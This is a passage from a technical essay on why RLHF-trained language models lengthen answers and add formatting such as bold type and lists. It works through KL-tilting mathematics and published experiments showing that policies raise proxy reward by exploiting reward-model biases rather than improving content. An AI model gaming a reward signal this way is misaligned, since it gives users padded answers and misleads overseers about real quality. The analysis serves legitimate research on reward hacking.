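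The reward a feature adds matters as well as the divergence it requires, and the feature's correlation with reward combines the two. Suppose a correct answer scores one standard deviation higher than a wrong one, where the standard deviation is that of rewards among equally correct answers. Correctness then correlates with reward at 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time, but only at 0.14 if it is right 2% of the time. In the 2% case, a correct answer would need to score more than seven standard deviations higher than a wrong one to match length's correlation of 0.72.

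The policy can still learn the rare fact eventually. Under the exact tilted solution with $\beta = 0.04$, a bonus of 0.24 points for a correct answer raises accuracy from 2% to 90%. How much divergence each change requires affects which comes first when the divergence budget is small, but it is a poor guide to where a long run ends.

### Illustration: reward that grows with every token

Keep the reference with a 1% chance of stopping at each token, and let the reward model add a fixed amount $a$ per token. Tilting multiplies the probability of an answer of length $L$ by $e^{aL/\beta}$. The reference's probabilities fall by a factor of about $e^{-1/100}$ with each extra token, so under the tilted policy they fall by $e^{-(1/100 - a/\beta)}$. Treating length as continuous, the new mean is

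$$\frac{1}{1/100 - a/\beta}.$$

If $a/\beta$ is 1/300, the mean becomes 150 tokens. At 1/200 it becomes 200, and at 1/100 no finite mean exists, because the bonus for each extra token fully offsets its falling probability. (With whole tokens, the mean at exactly 1/100 is finite but about 19,900, and it becomes infinite at about 1/99.5.)

Only the ratio matters because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. With $\beta = 0.04$, the critical ratio corresponds to 0.04 points per hundred tokens. A reward model that scored WebGPT answers based only on which was longer would score the longer one 0.23 points higher. A preference far too weak to notice in a reward model's scores could therefore cause runaway growth in this example.

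The example leaves out several safeguards in real runs. Developers cap the number of tokens, the reward may stop rising with length beyond some point, and training usually ends well short of the exact optimum. The shape of the length distribution matters even more. If lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29 tokens, tilting at the critical ratio shifts the mean by $29^2/100$, or only about eight tokens.

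Heavier tails have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's distribution under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always copies the reference but very occasionally produces an answer with extremely high reward. With light tails, the largest possible gain in mean reward shrinks to zero as the allowed divergence does.

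The rewards Starling gave to 16,000 samples from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, which suggests that catastrophic cases of this kind are unlikely. However, those samples were at most 133 tokens long, so we can't tell from them how the reward behaves when answers are much longer.

### How much real answers vary in length

The constant-stopping example predicts far too much variation in length for the WebGPT model. Under that assumption, the longest of eight answers would average 272 tokens, but the measured average was 141. This makes sense because a real model is much more likely to stop at the end of a finished answer than in the middle of a sentence.

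In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on mathematics, coding, chat and long-form tasks. Across the eight combinations of model and task, an answer's typical deviation from its prompt's median length was between 11.5% and 18.2% of that median. If the chance of stopping were the same at every token, the deviation would be 100% of the median.

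Other measurements show much more variation. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The standard deviation of answer length averaged 109% of the mean, about what constant stopping would produce, and exceeded the mean for 78.6% of prompts. But an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of constant stopping, fitted only 10.7% of prompts adequately, while a log-normal fitted 60.3% and a still heavier-tailed distribution fitted about 93%. The paper's explanation is that the chance of stopping varies greatly between answers and is very low for some, for example while the model is writing a structured object.

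Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts, since an open conversation can lead to either a one-line reply or an essay. Sampling also matters, because a set of 16 answers will often miss a very long one that occurs once in 50 draws. Such an answer also affects the standard deviation more than it affects the typical deviation from the median.

The difference greatly affects how much divergence extra length requires. The figures below are illustrative, in nats, for a reference policy with a mean length of 100 tokens.

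| Assumed distribution of lengths | Raising the mean to 150 | Raising the mean to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of stopping | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 109 tokens | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 29 tokens | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 20 tokens | 3.1 | 12.5 |

The log-normal figures assume that the policy stretches every answer by the same factor. In principle, it could add length with less divergence, because a log-normal has the kind of heavy tail that Kwa and colleagues describe. In the last row, where the variation is close to what Wang, Qian and colleagues measured, lengthening answers by half takes about as much divergence as teaching the rare fact. Adding length therefore takes less divergence than teaching facts on prompts that the reference model answers at widely varying lengths, but this difference largely disappears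 for large increases in length on prompts where its answers vary little.

### Costs that the examples leave out

These calculations assume that the policy changes only its distribution of lengths. In practice, it also changes its word choice, and KL adds up over tokens. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes the usual implementation, which computes the penalty at every token position and adds the reward only at the last one.

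Suppose training has shifted word choices by an average of 0.01 nats per token. A 100-token answer then carries one nat of divergence. Another 50 tokens add half a nat, five times the divergence from the stopping decisions that produced them. Extra length therefore adds the least divergence at the start of training, while the policy still writes like the reference, and adds more as other changes accumulate.

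The calculations also give the minimum KL needed for the extra length, and an optimiser may use more. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. This may help explain why PPO uses so much more KL than best-of-n.

Even so, some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning favours low-KL changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks and found that, among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest in KL to the original model. This makes it more plausible that low-KL changes come early, but the result concerns policies that have finished learning a task, so it doesn't establish the order in which a policy's behaviours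 change during training.

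## Why are length and formatting easy to reach and low in risk?

Training may not find a change quickly even if the change needs little divergence. The exact tilted policy is defined separately for each prompt and takes every possible answer into account. A real policy learns from a handful of sampled answers per prompt and uses the same weights for all prompts. Both limitations favour length and formatting over rare or specialised content.

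### Training reweights answers that the policy already writes

PPO and GRPO are *policy-gradient* methods. Leaving out the KL penalty, they adjust the policy along an estimate of

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward of the group. If all the sampled answers share some property, the update contains no information about whether dropping that property would raise the reward.

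Suppose GRPO draws eight answers to a prompt that the policy gets right 2% of the time. The chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.98^8$, or 15%. In the other 85% of groups, all eight are wrong, so correctness can't affect the update. The eight answers almost always differ in length, so nearly every group contains some evidence on whether longer answers score higher. The covariance between a behaviour and the reward gives the average push on that behaviour, but for a rare behaviour, all of that push comes from a few groups.

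Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related lower bound on the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward among the policy's answers to one prompt, averaged over the training prompts. A variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes the bound ten times longer. If a reward model gave one point for a correct answer and zero for any other, the variance would be 0.25 for a policy that was right half the time, and about a thousandth of that for one that was right once in 4,000 answers. The proof builds on *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), which showed that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance.

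A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one, if the accurate model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory.

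The theorem concerns total reward, so it doesn't rank length against other features, and high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. But the theorem helps explain how a reward model could favour both correct and long answers yet affect only length early in training. On a hard prompt, the policy's answers differ in length from the start but hardly differ in correctness.

### One adjustment serves every prompt

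A batch might contain four prompts: the request for sleep advice, a question about the boiling point of ethanol, a bug in a Python function and a proverb to translate. On each prompt, the policy writes a long answer half the time and, independently, gets the content right half the time. The reward model gives one point for length and one for correctness, so the two are equally common and equally rewarded.

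Now let a single parameter control length on all four prompts, while correctness on each prompt has a parameter of its own. Each parameter sets a probability through the logistic function $\sigma$. The slope of the batch's average reward is

$$\tfrac14\,(4 \times 0.25) = 0.25 \quad\text{for length}, \qquad \tfrac14 \times 0.25 = 0.0625 \quad\text{for each content parameter.}$$

After one gradient step of size 1, the chance of a long answer rises from 50% to 56.2% on every prompt, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 51.6%. The chance of a long answer rises about four times as much because all four prompts push the length parameter in the same direction. In a batch of 64 prompts, the slope for the length parameter would be 64 times that for a content parameter.

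Length's advantage depends on longer answers being rewarded across prompts. If longer answers gain a point on three prompts and lose one on the fourth, the slope for length falls to 0.125, and if the prompts split two and two, it falls to zero. A length preference that varies with the question, as Bu and colleagues think it should, therefore gives a much weaker shared push than a preference for length on every prompt.

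Some improvements to content, such as a habit of rechecking arithmetic, would also help on many prompts. If the policy already rechecked sometimes, the gradients favouring it would add up across prompts, as they do for length. Facts are more specific. Learning a fact about ethanol doesn't help the policy answer a prompt about a proverb, and because both prompts use the same weights, an update for one may slightly worsen the answer to the other.

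Adam, the usual optimiser, would erase the difference between 0.25 and 0.0625 in this example, because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. In a real network, length and content share parameters, so this rescaling can't even them out so neatly. Whether the shared push survives in practice is an empirical question.

### Behaviours that are easy to tell apart

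The closest evidence comes from DPO. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to take on personas such as "risk seeking" or "subscribes to Buddhism". Each persona had 500 statements that fit it and 500 that didn't. DPO trained the model to answer Yes when asked whether it would say a statement that fit, and No for one that didn't.

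A persona is more *distinguishable* if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement are further apart on average. When DPO trained only the model's last layer, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas. The same happened when AdamW updated all the weights, and with Mistral-7B.

Their main theorem covers training of the last layer. If the representations have $d$ dimensions and the distance between the two averages is $d^{\Delta}$, then with high probability the weights after $t$ steps have moved by at most

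$$6\,\beta'\,\eta\, t\, d^{\Delta - 1/2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ a rescaled version of DPO's $\beta$. This is only a ceiling, and a higher ceiling doesn't prove faster learning. A second theorem supplies a floor. If the statements of each kind cluster tightly enough, the boundary that the model draws between them turns towards the ideal one at a rate at least proportional to the distance.

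When DPO trains $m$ behaviours together, the first update is proportional to the average of their difference vectors, $\bar b = \frac1m\sum_i b_i$. Here $b_i$ is the average representation of the positive examples of behaviour $i$ minus that of the negative ones. The update helps behaviour $i$ in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. If two behaviours have vectors at right angles with lengths 3 and 1, their dot products with the average are 4.5 and 0.5, so the behaviour whose vector is three times as long gets nine times as much help from the first step. Im and Li trained pairs of personas together, and the loss fell faster for the persona with the larger dot product.

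The formula also describes the batch of four prompts, if each $b_i$ stands for what the model learns from one prompt. Averaging preserves the components that the prompts share and shrinks the rest. Unlike most work on this topic, these experiments show an order, because the loss curves follow each persona through training. However, every answer was a single word, so neither length nor layout could vary. A network can presumably distinguish a long answer from a short one easily, but Im and Li didn't measure that.

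### Style features in a trained adapter

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied what preference optimisation changes inside a model. They froze two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many thousands. They trained an adapter to strengthen or weaken these features at one layer, using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy and divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

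A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" covered markdown, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics. In the smaller model, the adapter raised the style share of active features by 155%, from 19% to about 50%, and cut the alignment share by 44%. In the larger one, the style share rose by 256% and the alignment share fell by 54%.

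A feature can be active without helping, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adapter's effect on each group and measured the loss.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without its effect on alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without its effect on style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

Removing the style changes undid 58% of the smaller model's improvement and 21% of the larger one's, while removing the alignment changes undid 1% and 6%, respectively. With new adapters trained without the ability to change the style features, the larger model still reached a loss of 2.62, so it could satisfy the preference data almost as well in other ways. The smaller model reached only 3.90.

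This is good evidence that style contributed more than alignment concepts, but it doesn't show whether style changed first, because Ferrao and colleagues analysed only finished adapters. The adapters were also poor policies. The larger model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the missing KL penalty let the adapter push style features to extremes. Average answer length fell in the smaller model and rose in the larger one, so amplifying style doesn't necessarily make answers longer.

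### Bold type, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of formatting, traces bias from the preference data through the reward model to the policy. It examines seven patterns: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". In 49,865 comparisons by users of the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. The gap for bold type was much wider when GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, where it appeared in 42.8% of preferred answers and 16.8% of the others.

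To isolate the effect of formatting, they took answers that contained a pattern, removed it and had each evaluator compare the two versions. The figures below show how often the version with the pattern won over 200 pairs per pattern, counting a tie as half a win.

| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
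| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

All five favoured bold type, but they disagreed about almost everything else. The FsfairX result for exclamation marks also suggests that benchmark splits can mislead. Shinoda and colleagues found FsfairX more accurate on RewardBench when the better answer had more exclamation marks, but here it usually scored an answer higher without them.

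Next, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences labelled by GPT-4, after deleting every example that contained the pattern being tested. The baseline model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. They then added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for bold rose to 88% and the preference for lists to 77.5%. For lists, even 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. The deletions had left no other examples of the pattern to counteract the added pairs.

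With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-it raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Lists also became more common under the baseline reward model, which had almost no bias for or against them in the paired test. The answers with lists were probably better in other ways that this model rewarded.

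The longer training runs started from a supervised model that seldom used bold. *Offline DPO* sampled five answers to each of 60,000 prompts from that model and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each. *Iterative DPO* split the prompts into three rounds and sampled new answers from the updated policy in each. The reward model in these runs scored answers with bold higher 83% of the time and answers with lists higher 80% of the time.

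| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

This is close to a direct test of the sampling argument, because the reward model chose the two patterns about equally often, while the starting model used lists 73 times as often as bold. If the starting model's rates were the same on every prompt, five of its answers would include some with lists and some without on 79% of prompts, but would include any bold on only 2%. As expected, offline DPO increased the use of lists by 18 percentage points and bold by 4.

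Bold text was rare at first, which delayed its spread but didn't prevent it. By the end of iterative DPO, the share of answers with bold had risen by almost as many percentage points as the share with lists, and its odds had risen about a hundredfold, compared with 3.4-fold for lists. Under exact tilting, equal reward bonuses would multiply the odds equally, so bold may have earned more reward per answer, though a win rate doesn't show the size of the reward gap. Shared weights probably also helped, since a policy that learns to use bold on a few prompts can start using it on others, which gives each round more bold answers to reinforce.

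The training rounds also show roughly which changes came first. Zhang and colleagues report that formatting after the first round was at about the level where offline DPO ended. By then, lists had therefore made roughly 60% of their eventual gain and bold about 15%, while the AlpacaEval win rate, at 20.7%, had made 46% of its gain. So lists, the common pattern, moved somewhat ahead of judged quality, and bold, the rare one, moved well behind it. This is one run with a deliberately biased reward model, and the win rate partly reflects formatting too, because GPT-4 was the judge. Zhang and colleagues say that format is easier to manipulate than content is to improve. The small changes in mathematics scores are consistent with this claim, although the training wasn't aimed at mathematics.

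### The chance that a change lowers the reward

A change is *low in risk* if it seldom lowers the proxy reward. For an edit $T$ applied to the policy's answers, the risk is

$$P_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(T(y)) < r(y)\big).$$

One reason to consider extra length low in risk is that language models write from left to right, so a paragraph added at the end leaves every earlier word unchanged. Changing a claim is riskier, because most replacements for a correct city name would be wrong, and a changed number in the second line of a calculation can invalidate every line below it.

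Policy gradients follow the average change in reward, so a risky change is still worth making if it raises reward enough on average. Risk matters because each update estimates that average from few samples. FsfairX favours bold in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%, so the majority of five independent comparisons would favour bold 99.9% of the time and lists 82% of the time. A small batch is therefore more likely to push the policy in the wrong direction on a high-risk change, even if the reward model favours that change on average.

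By this definition, only some kinds of formatting are low in risk. Bold type has a risk of 2% under ArmoRM and 4.5% under FsfairX, but the risk is 49.5% for adding lists under ArmoRM and 85% for adding emojis under FsfairX.

Adding text can also lower an answer's score, because a reward model normally scores the answer as a whole. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows this with a model built to give meaningful scores to unfinished answers as well as finished ones. When the question was the capital of Italy, "Rome" alone scored highest. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, and the score only partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be true. A false suffix, "The City of Love", also lowered it. A single short factual question is an unfavourable case for extra words, but each statement added to any answer is another chance to be wrong.

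Reward models differ in how they score repetition. In an example from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), a reward model that scores whole segments of text gave repeated sentences consistently low rewards, while one that scores individual tokens still rewarded parts of the second repeat highly. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) padded UltraFeedback answers and scored them with a metric designed to count new, relevant information. Irrelevant or repeated text barely changed the score, while new relevant text raised it much more. Under such a metric, padding hardly lowers the score but doesn't raise it either, so a policy would have no reason to add it.

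The position of the added text seems to matter little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested rewards based on checking an answer against a list of criteria. At least in medicine and science, equal amounts of added text had almost the same effect on the reward whether they came at the end of the answer or inside it. This weakens the idea that adding text at the end is especially safe.

All these tests edit finished answers, whereas a policy in training compares its own longer and shorter samples. If length and reward follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two answers scores lower with probability

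$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

At the WebGPT correlation of 0.72, this is 24%. At 0.134, the highest value for the newer reward models, it is 46%, only slightly better than chance. Length was therefore fairly safe against the reward models of 2023 but is much less safe against some recent ones.

The risk of altering content depends on how often the policy is right. If the reward model usually scores correct solutions above wrong ones, turning a correct solution into a wrong one will usually lower the reward. But a policy that is right 2% of the time has few correct solutions to lose, and most changes to its answers replace one error with another.

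## Do training runs show length moving first?

Published training runs give better evidence that length accounts for the largest share of the reward gain than that it gives the steepest gain or changes first. On two of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used in 2023, most of PPO's reward gain came from writing longer answers. Experiments with DPO suggest that length matters most when the KL budget is small, which is relevant to how steep the gain from length is. In some runs length also changes within the first few dozen steps, but hardly anyone has tracked both length and answer quality closely enough to show which changed first.

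### How much of the reward gain came through length

The non-length reward gain comes from splitting an average in two. Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the shares of old and new answers that fall into length bucket $b$, and let $r_b$ and $r'_b$ be their mean rewards. With equal numbers of old and new answers, and some of each in every bucket, the total gain is exactly

$$\sum_b \tfrac12(p_b+q_b)(r'_b-r_b) \;+\; \sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,\tfrac12(r_b+r'_b).$$

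The first sum is the non-length gain. The second is the gain from moving answers into higher-scoring buckets. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones 1, and training adds 0.1 to both while raising the share of long answers from 10% to 90%. The average reward rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Of that 0.9-point gain, 0.1 is non-length and 0.8 comes from the shift towards long answers.

When the KL budget $K$ is small, length should account for a share $\rho^2$ of the reward gain, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length among the reference policy's answers. A slightly tilted policy gains $\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$ in reward and $\rho\,\sigma_L\sqrt{2K}$ in length, where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of reward and length. Among the reference policy's answers, each extra token goes with $\rho\,\sigma_r/\sigma_L$ more reward on average. Multiplying that by the added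 length gives $\rho^2\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$, which is $\rho^2$ times the total gain.

| Non-length share of the reward gain | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the correlation | 48% | 70% | 55% |
| Measured, standard PPO | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Measured, PPO with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The predicted order of the datasets is correct in both rows, but the measured share is lower than predicted in all six cases. On WebGPT, about half of the gain was predicted to come through length, and the measured share was 98%.

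Length therefore contributed more than any other feature on WebGPT and RLCD. The same may be true of Stack Exchange, because the other 53% there could be spread over many features that each contributed less than length.

### Why length took more than its predicted share

One possible reason is that the runs went far beyond the small budgets for which the prediction holds. Lengthening the WebGPT answers to 230 tokens takes at least about 10 nats if lengths follow a bell curve. But a large budget isn't enough by itself, because if reward and length follow a joint bell curve, tilting shifts their means without changing their covariance, so the share stays at $\rho^2$ however far the policy moves.

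A large budget increases length's share of the gain if other features reach their limits before length does. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct and a correct answer earns 0.3 points, while length independently contributes a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The two features then add equally to the variance of the reward, and under light tilting each supplies half of the gain. With $\beta = 0.04$, the exact tilted policy is almost always correct, which adds 0.15 points, while length adds 0.56 points. Length's share of the gain rises from 50% to 79%. The total gain of 0.71 points is close to what PPO achieved on WebGPT, so this effect could plausibly explain much of the discrepancy there, though not all of it.

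The length caps probably explain some more of the reward gain attributed to length. Singhal and colleagues capped answers at 156 tokens during PPO training on WebGPT and RLCD, but at 256 tokens when they evaluated the finished policies. The trained WebGPT policy averaged 230 tokens in evaluation, well above any length scored during PPO training. The policy presumably learned to stop less often and kept doing so beyond the training cap, where the reward model still scored longer answers higher. The bucket analysis attributes all of that extra reward to length.

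The buckets may also understate improvement at equal length. A 140-token answer is unusually long for the old WebGPT policy but unusually short for the new one, so the old answers in that bucket tend to come from questions that call for long answers, and the new ones from questions that call for short answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers to questions that call for length, the new policy's answers will look worse than they would if both policies had answered the same questions.

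PPO doesn't compute the exact tilted policy. When most prompts push the policy towards longer responses, length can grow faster than the correlation between length and reward within a single prompt implies.

### What a stronger KL penalty changed

If a policy first moves away from the reference model by writing longer responses, keeping it closer to that model should lower the share of the reward gain that doesn't come from length. Tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12 lowered that share on RLCD, but raised it slightly on Stack Exchange and from 2% to 15% on WebGPT.

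The non-length share rose on WebGPT because the total gain shrank. The non-length gain itself changed by only 0.01 points, from 0.02 with the standard penalty to 0.03 with the stronger one. Singhal and colleagues also report the total inconsistently. Their bucket analysis gives 0.20 points for the stronger penalty, but the average rewards they list elsewhere imply 0.39, which would make the non-length share about 8%.

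Those average rewards are more informative when set beside the lengths.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model: tokens, reward | 100, −0.45 | 203, 0.05 | 59, 4.4 |
| Stronger penalty: tokens, reward | 120, −0.06 | 250, 0.30 | 97, 5.2 |
| Standard penalty: tokens, reward | 230, 0.25 | 257, 0.74 | 94, 5.5 |

On RLCD, the policy with the stronger penalty wrote answers as long as the standard policy's but achieved only 73% of its reward gain. On Stack Exchange, it achieved 87% of the standard policy's length increase and 36% of its reward gain. If the stronger penalty shows roughly what a policy does with a smaller budget, all or most of the length increase on both datasets came before other changes raised the reward further. On Stack Exchange, though, answers were close to the 256-token limit and could hardly have grown longer.

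For WebGPT, by contrast, over half of the eventual reward gain came with the first 20 extra tokens, and the rest came with the next 110. This fits a reward that rises steeply with length at first and then flattens.

All of this assumes that a tightly constrained run resembles an early stage of a loosely constrained one, but a run doesn't necessarily use its KL budget in a fixed order. Singhal and colleagues found that KL usually fell in the second half of training, once the policy had raised its reward and the penalty pulled it back towards the starting model.

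### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also dropped the reward model altogether and ran PPO on a score that depends only on length,

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack Exchange and 120 on RLCD. As a control, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

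| Win rate against the starting model, mean tokens | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| Length-only PPO | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so as far as these annotators could tell, length-only PPO did as well as PPO with a learned reward model on all three datasets.

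The control rules out the simplest explanation, that annotators prefer more words. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than a typical answer from length-only PPO and won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that has to write longer answers while staying close to that model may learn to write fuller descriptions. Results on RLCD were weak without the penalty, which fits this idea.

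The extra length in these runs therefore can't all be padding, though much of it on WebGPT looks like padding. Length-only PPO added 18 tokens and gained six points in win rate, while standard PPO added 130 tokens and gained eight.

The experiment shows that optimising length is enough to get the judged improvement, but it doesn't show whether standard PPO got its improvement that way or in what order the changes came.

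Experiments that tried to stop answers from getting longer give some further evidence about whether length moves first. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, a length penalty stopped the reward from rising during training. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, replacing overlong answers with other samples from the batch had the same effect. Where the reward did rise despite these measures, answers still lengthened, to 127 tokens on WebGPT and 72 on RLCD. So within a normal run of 150 to 200 steps, PPO often failed to increase the reward without lengthening answers. The measures may also have destabilised training for unrelated reasons, since stricter versions generally hampered convergence.

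### Length and KL budget in DPO

The DPO regression by Rafailov and colleagues relates length directly to the KL budget. For Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts with seven values of $\beta$, they fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

to the model's own summaries of posts it hadn't seen. Here $|y|$ is the summary's length, and the left side is DPO's implicit reward divided by $\beta$. Length explained more of the variation at small KL budgets and in small models, with the 1-billion-parameter model well ahead of the other two.

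There is a dull way to get a high figure in this regression. The left side adds up over tokens, so a policy that merely changed its wording a little everywhere would also score higher on longer summaries. Suppose each token independently adds an average of $\mu$ nats with a variance of $2\mu$, which is about right for small changes. If length has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it then explains a share

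$$\frac{\mu\sigma^2}{\mu\sigma^2 + 2m}$$

of the variation (for a regression with an intercept). With a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, this is 4% at 0.01 nats per token and 31% at 0.1. The artefact therefore grows with KL, whereas Rafailov and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Changes in wording alone don't seem able to produce their result, which makes it more likely that policies with small budgets really had changed mainly their length.

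The fit doesn't show whether summaries got longer or shorter, but DPO usually lengthens answers. In Singhal and colleagues' DPO runs, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

A second comparison bears more directly on steepness. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an added length penalty. At small KL budgets, it had a lower win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than the same model trained without the penalty, although it did better once they corrected the win rates for length. The lower win rate is what one would expect if length were the steepest direction. However, it reflects GPT-4's judgments rather than proxy reward, and GPT-4 may have preferred the longer summaries.

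### Answer length during training

Most recent papers report length at the start and end of a run, or describe the length curve in a sentence. A typical example is *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which reports that answers doubled in length in its Qwen3-8B run.

Comparing the smaller Qwen3-4B before and after training reveals little, because its answers grew longer on both benchmarks while its score rose on one and fell on the other. Under ordinary GRPO, its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 as its answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. On AlpacaEval, the same policy's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

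The variant with rescaled rewards provides better evidence on timing. It multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to its group. Even so, answers lengthened at first and became shorter again only once performance had stabilised. Length can therefore rise early even when the reward discourages it. The paper's explanation is that the policy first expands its answers to secure real improvements and then trims what it doesn't need. If that is right, some of the early growth was useful, and only the later growth under ordinary GRPO was an exploit. (Some of it may not come from the reward at all, since a token-level loss can lengthen answers by itself, as *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports.)

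Other DPO runs also suggest that length stops changing last. Rafailov and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues in which answers kept getting longer after the win rate had stopped improving. In Rafailov and colleagues' own runs with wide KL budgets, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the training data, so quality was improving early too.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), Li, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using prompts that asked for concise answers. Answers had reached the cap of 1,024 tokens by step 60, at most about a quarter of the way through the run. GPT-4 rated the finished policy 3.99 out of 5, up from 3.59 for the starting model, but these ratings don't show whether quality had improved by step 60. It gave 3.98 to a second policy, trained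 against a small scoring model that compares each answer with a reference answer. Human reviewers found the first policy's answers overly verbose, and Li and colleagues think GPT-4's preference for length inflated that policy's rating.

### A frozen reward and a refitted one

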